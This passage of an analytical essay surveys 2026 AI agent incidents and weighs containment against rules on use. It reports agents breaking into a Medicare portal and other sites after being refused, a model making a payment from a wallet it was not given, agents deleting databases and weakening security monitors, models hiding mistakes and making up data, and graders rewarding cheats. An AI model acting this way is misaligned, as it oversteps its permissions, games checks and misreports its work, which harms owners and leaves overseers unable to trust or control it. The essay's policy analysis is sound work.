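Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach of an Australian Medicare portal from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

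OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator and has not published its full review of the case.

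The slow response is more worrying than the damage. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. If the AI agent had kept its access or copied patients' records, Australia would have had no warning for almost three months.

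The agent probably had permission to use the web, since its task was to look things up, but nobody had permitted it to break into the portal. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, which would have prevented this breach. A business that buys a research agent can't do the same, because it is paying for one that can use the web. It could instead have the agent stop and ask a person whenever a website refuses a request. Fixing the portal's security flaw would have kept out human intruders as well as this agent, as Sotos's argument about protecting vulnerable systems implies.

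Two other June cases had a similar pattern. In one, a government website blocked an agent's request for data on hospital beds. The agent found a way round the block and downloaded 24 years of records, though it questioned whether its actions were ethical before it continued. In the other, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was being tested when it made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then dismissed the concern on the grounds that the money was "effectively abandoned".

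Containment and rules on use don't address why these agents carried on. A second AI that graded the hospital-data agent's work did not consistently treat the unauthorised access as a problem. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, suggested a similar explanation for the Hugging Face breach. He argued that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely to happen again. If he is right, developers need to fix how they train models, which counts against the view that safety work on the model itself is mostly misplaced.

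Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes reports from September, published by OpenAI, in which models hid their mistakes and made up data. Access was not the main problem in these cases. A network barrier would not stop a made-up figure from reaching the person who asked for it, so someone has to check the work.

### Misusing the access people gave

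In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted important files and whole databases without their consent. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) collects these reports in an AI-generated summary, so the details may be unreliable. An agent that writes software usually has permission to change files, and the same permission often allows it to delete them. If the reports are right, the model did not have to escape from anything to cause this damage. Backups would have limited the losses, and so would requiring a person to confirm any large deletion.

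An agent with permission to change software may also be able to change the software that supervises it. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two incidents inside OpenAI in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

Outsiders can also take over an AI that has access. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, "FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...", November 2026). According to Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool (Futurism, November 2026).

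The tool was one of Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's November article "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says", the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. Confining the tool to Binance's systems would not have helped, because it was useful to the thieves there. Narrower permissions might have helped, as might a rule requiring a person's approval before any AI could take part in moving large sums.

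Binance is a good example of the danger that critics say takeover stories overlook. A company gave an AI access, and people with bad intentions used it. But the $6.3 billion should not all be counted as damage done by AI. The thieves had spent months preparing and might have got in some other way, and exchanges had lost large sums to hackers long before they had AI tools to hijack.

The most serious case is military. Newsweek's November 2026 article "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" covers Maven, an AI-based targeting system from the software company Palantir. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on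 AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the government can say how much Maven contributed. A person working from an old map could have made the same mistake. But a thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once and may have prepared some targets long before, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one, but it suggests there may have been little time to notice that a record was out of date.

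Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..."). If a developer cannot find out how an army used its model, rules that bind only developers will not govern that use. A military rule requiring someone to check recent evidence before every strike would apply whether the error came from a person or a program.

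An AI can also mislead people when it has access to nothing but their attention. Before the American midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results in November 2026, in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters". In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

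Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers. The test doesn't show how many voters asked such questions, or whether anyone missed a vote as a result. Companies could cheaply fix the problem it found, for example by sending people who ask about deadlines or polling places to the official election website.

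### Taking access on a simulated network

The cases in which people gave an AI too much access support the critics' emphasis on permissions, but permissions protect an organisation only if an AI cannot get round them. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported evidence that some can, in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". The two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded.

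The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave them more initial access than intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might have staff who would notice an intruder and shut it out. But the network was well protected, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in.

The result is some evidence that a capable model can gain access nobody gave it, a claim that defenders of the lone-seed story used to support mostly with argument. But the models had some access at the start, so they were more like a company's agent with a few permissions than an AI with nothing. The test therefore makes integrated systems look more dangerous too. If an agent that is allowed to read a company's staff calendar can use that access to take control of the payroll, the company can learn little about what the agent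 can do from its list of permissions.

This weakens the contrast between containing an AI and governing its use. A bank that lets an AI see accounts but not move money is containing it within the bank. The bank needs sensible rules about what the AI may do and security good enough to enforce them. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to extend an AI's permissions gradually depends on the same security.

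Earlier tests by the same institute provide some evidence about whether models that can break into systems will do so against instructions. OpenAI says in its account of outside cybersecurity tests that agents were told to attack only a simulated network, but also had live internet access to download tools. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the network they were allowed to attack. These are separate from OpenAI's 19 published cases, and only two involved an OpenAI model. The other 17 involved models from another company, so the problem is not confined to the developer with the longest public list of cases.

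### What incident records leave out

Records of incidents seldom include how often an AI did the same job without trouble. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The 19 published cases would be a tiny proportion of those runs, but not a true rate, because the company chose which cases to publish and its review may have missed others.

OpenAI has made a rare attempt to measure how often AI systems misbehave, by monitoring its own coding agents. According to AiNews, an automated system reviewed tens of millions of the agents' working sessions, and the most common kinds of misbehaviour each affected less than 1%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 cases in ten million sessions. The rate also doesn't measure how much was at stake in each session, and one bad decision about a power station could matter more than thousands of concealed coding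 errors.

Companies also decide what outsiders hear. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, describes a voluntary system for investigating and publishing cases of misalignment. OpenAI created it after a press report exposed an incident involving its agents and a wiki. In a reply reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

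Even a company that discloses a lot may leave things out. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes how outside researchers found attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico that OpenAI had not disclosed. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). That number is not directly comparable with the 19 published cases, because one case can affect many organisations. A company that published nothing would appear to have a better record than OpenAI even if its agents were worse.

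The definition of an incident also affects which harms are recorded. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and hid this. Its compilers say they cannot rule out worse cases that nobody reported or caught. The catalogue would exclude an obedient system that helped an army to hit the wrong building, or a chatbot that gave a voter the wrong date while working normally. OpenAI's framework likewise covers only misalignment. A reader who relied on these sources would see many cases of disobedience but very little of the harm that AI can do while working as its owners intended.

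Counting cases therefore gives a different impression from measuring harm. Most of the detailed reports about OpenAI's agents concern access the agents took for themselves, often during tests, and the known damage was small. The largest losses of life and money among these cases, at Minab and Binance, involved systems that people had chosen to give access. That contrast would be much weaker if the Pentagon's unpublished findings show that AI played only a minor part in the Minab strike.

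*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers, and the organisations that use their agents, keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system and information about the tools it could use. These records would help investigators establish whether an agent had been given the access it used. Investigators would still need a count of uneventful uses to work out how often agents fail.

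None of these cases resembles a takeover. In the Hugging Face breach, the closest of them to an escape story, the agents were trying to get better test scores and lost their access when people intervened. The record so far is only weak evidence about the future. It fits equally well with the early part of Karnofsky's scenario, when people catch a few AIs misbehaving, and with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such failures are engineering problems.
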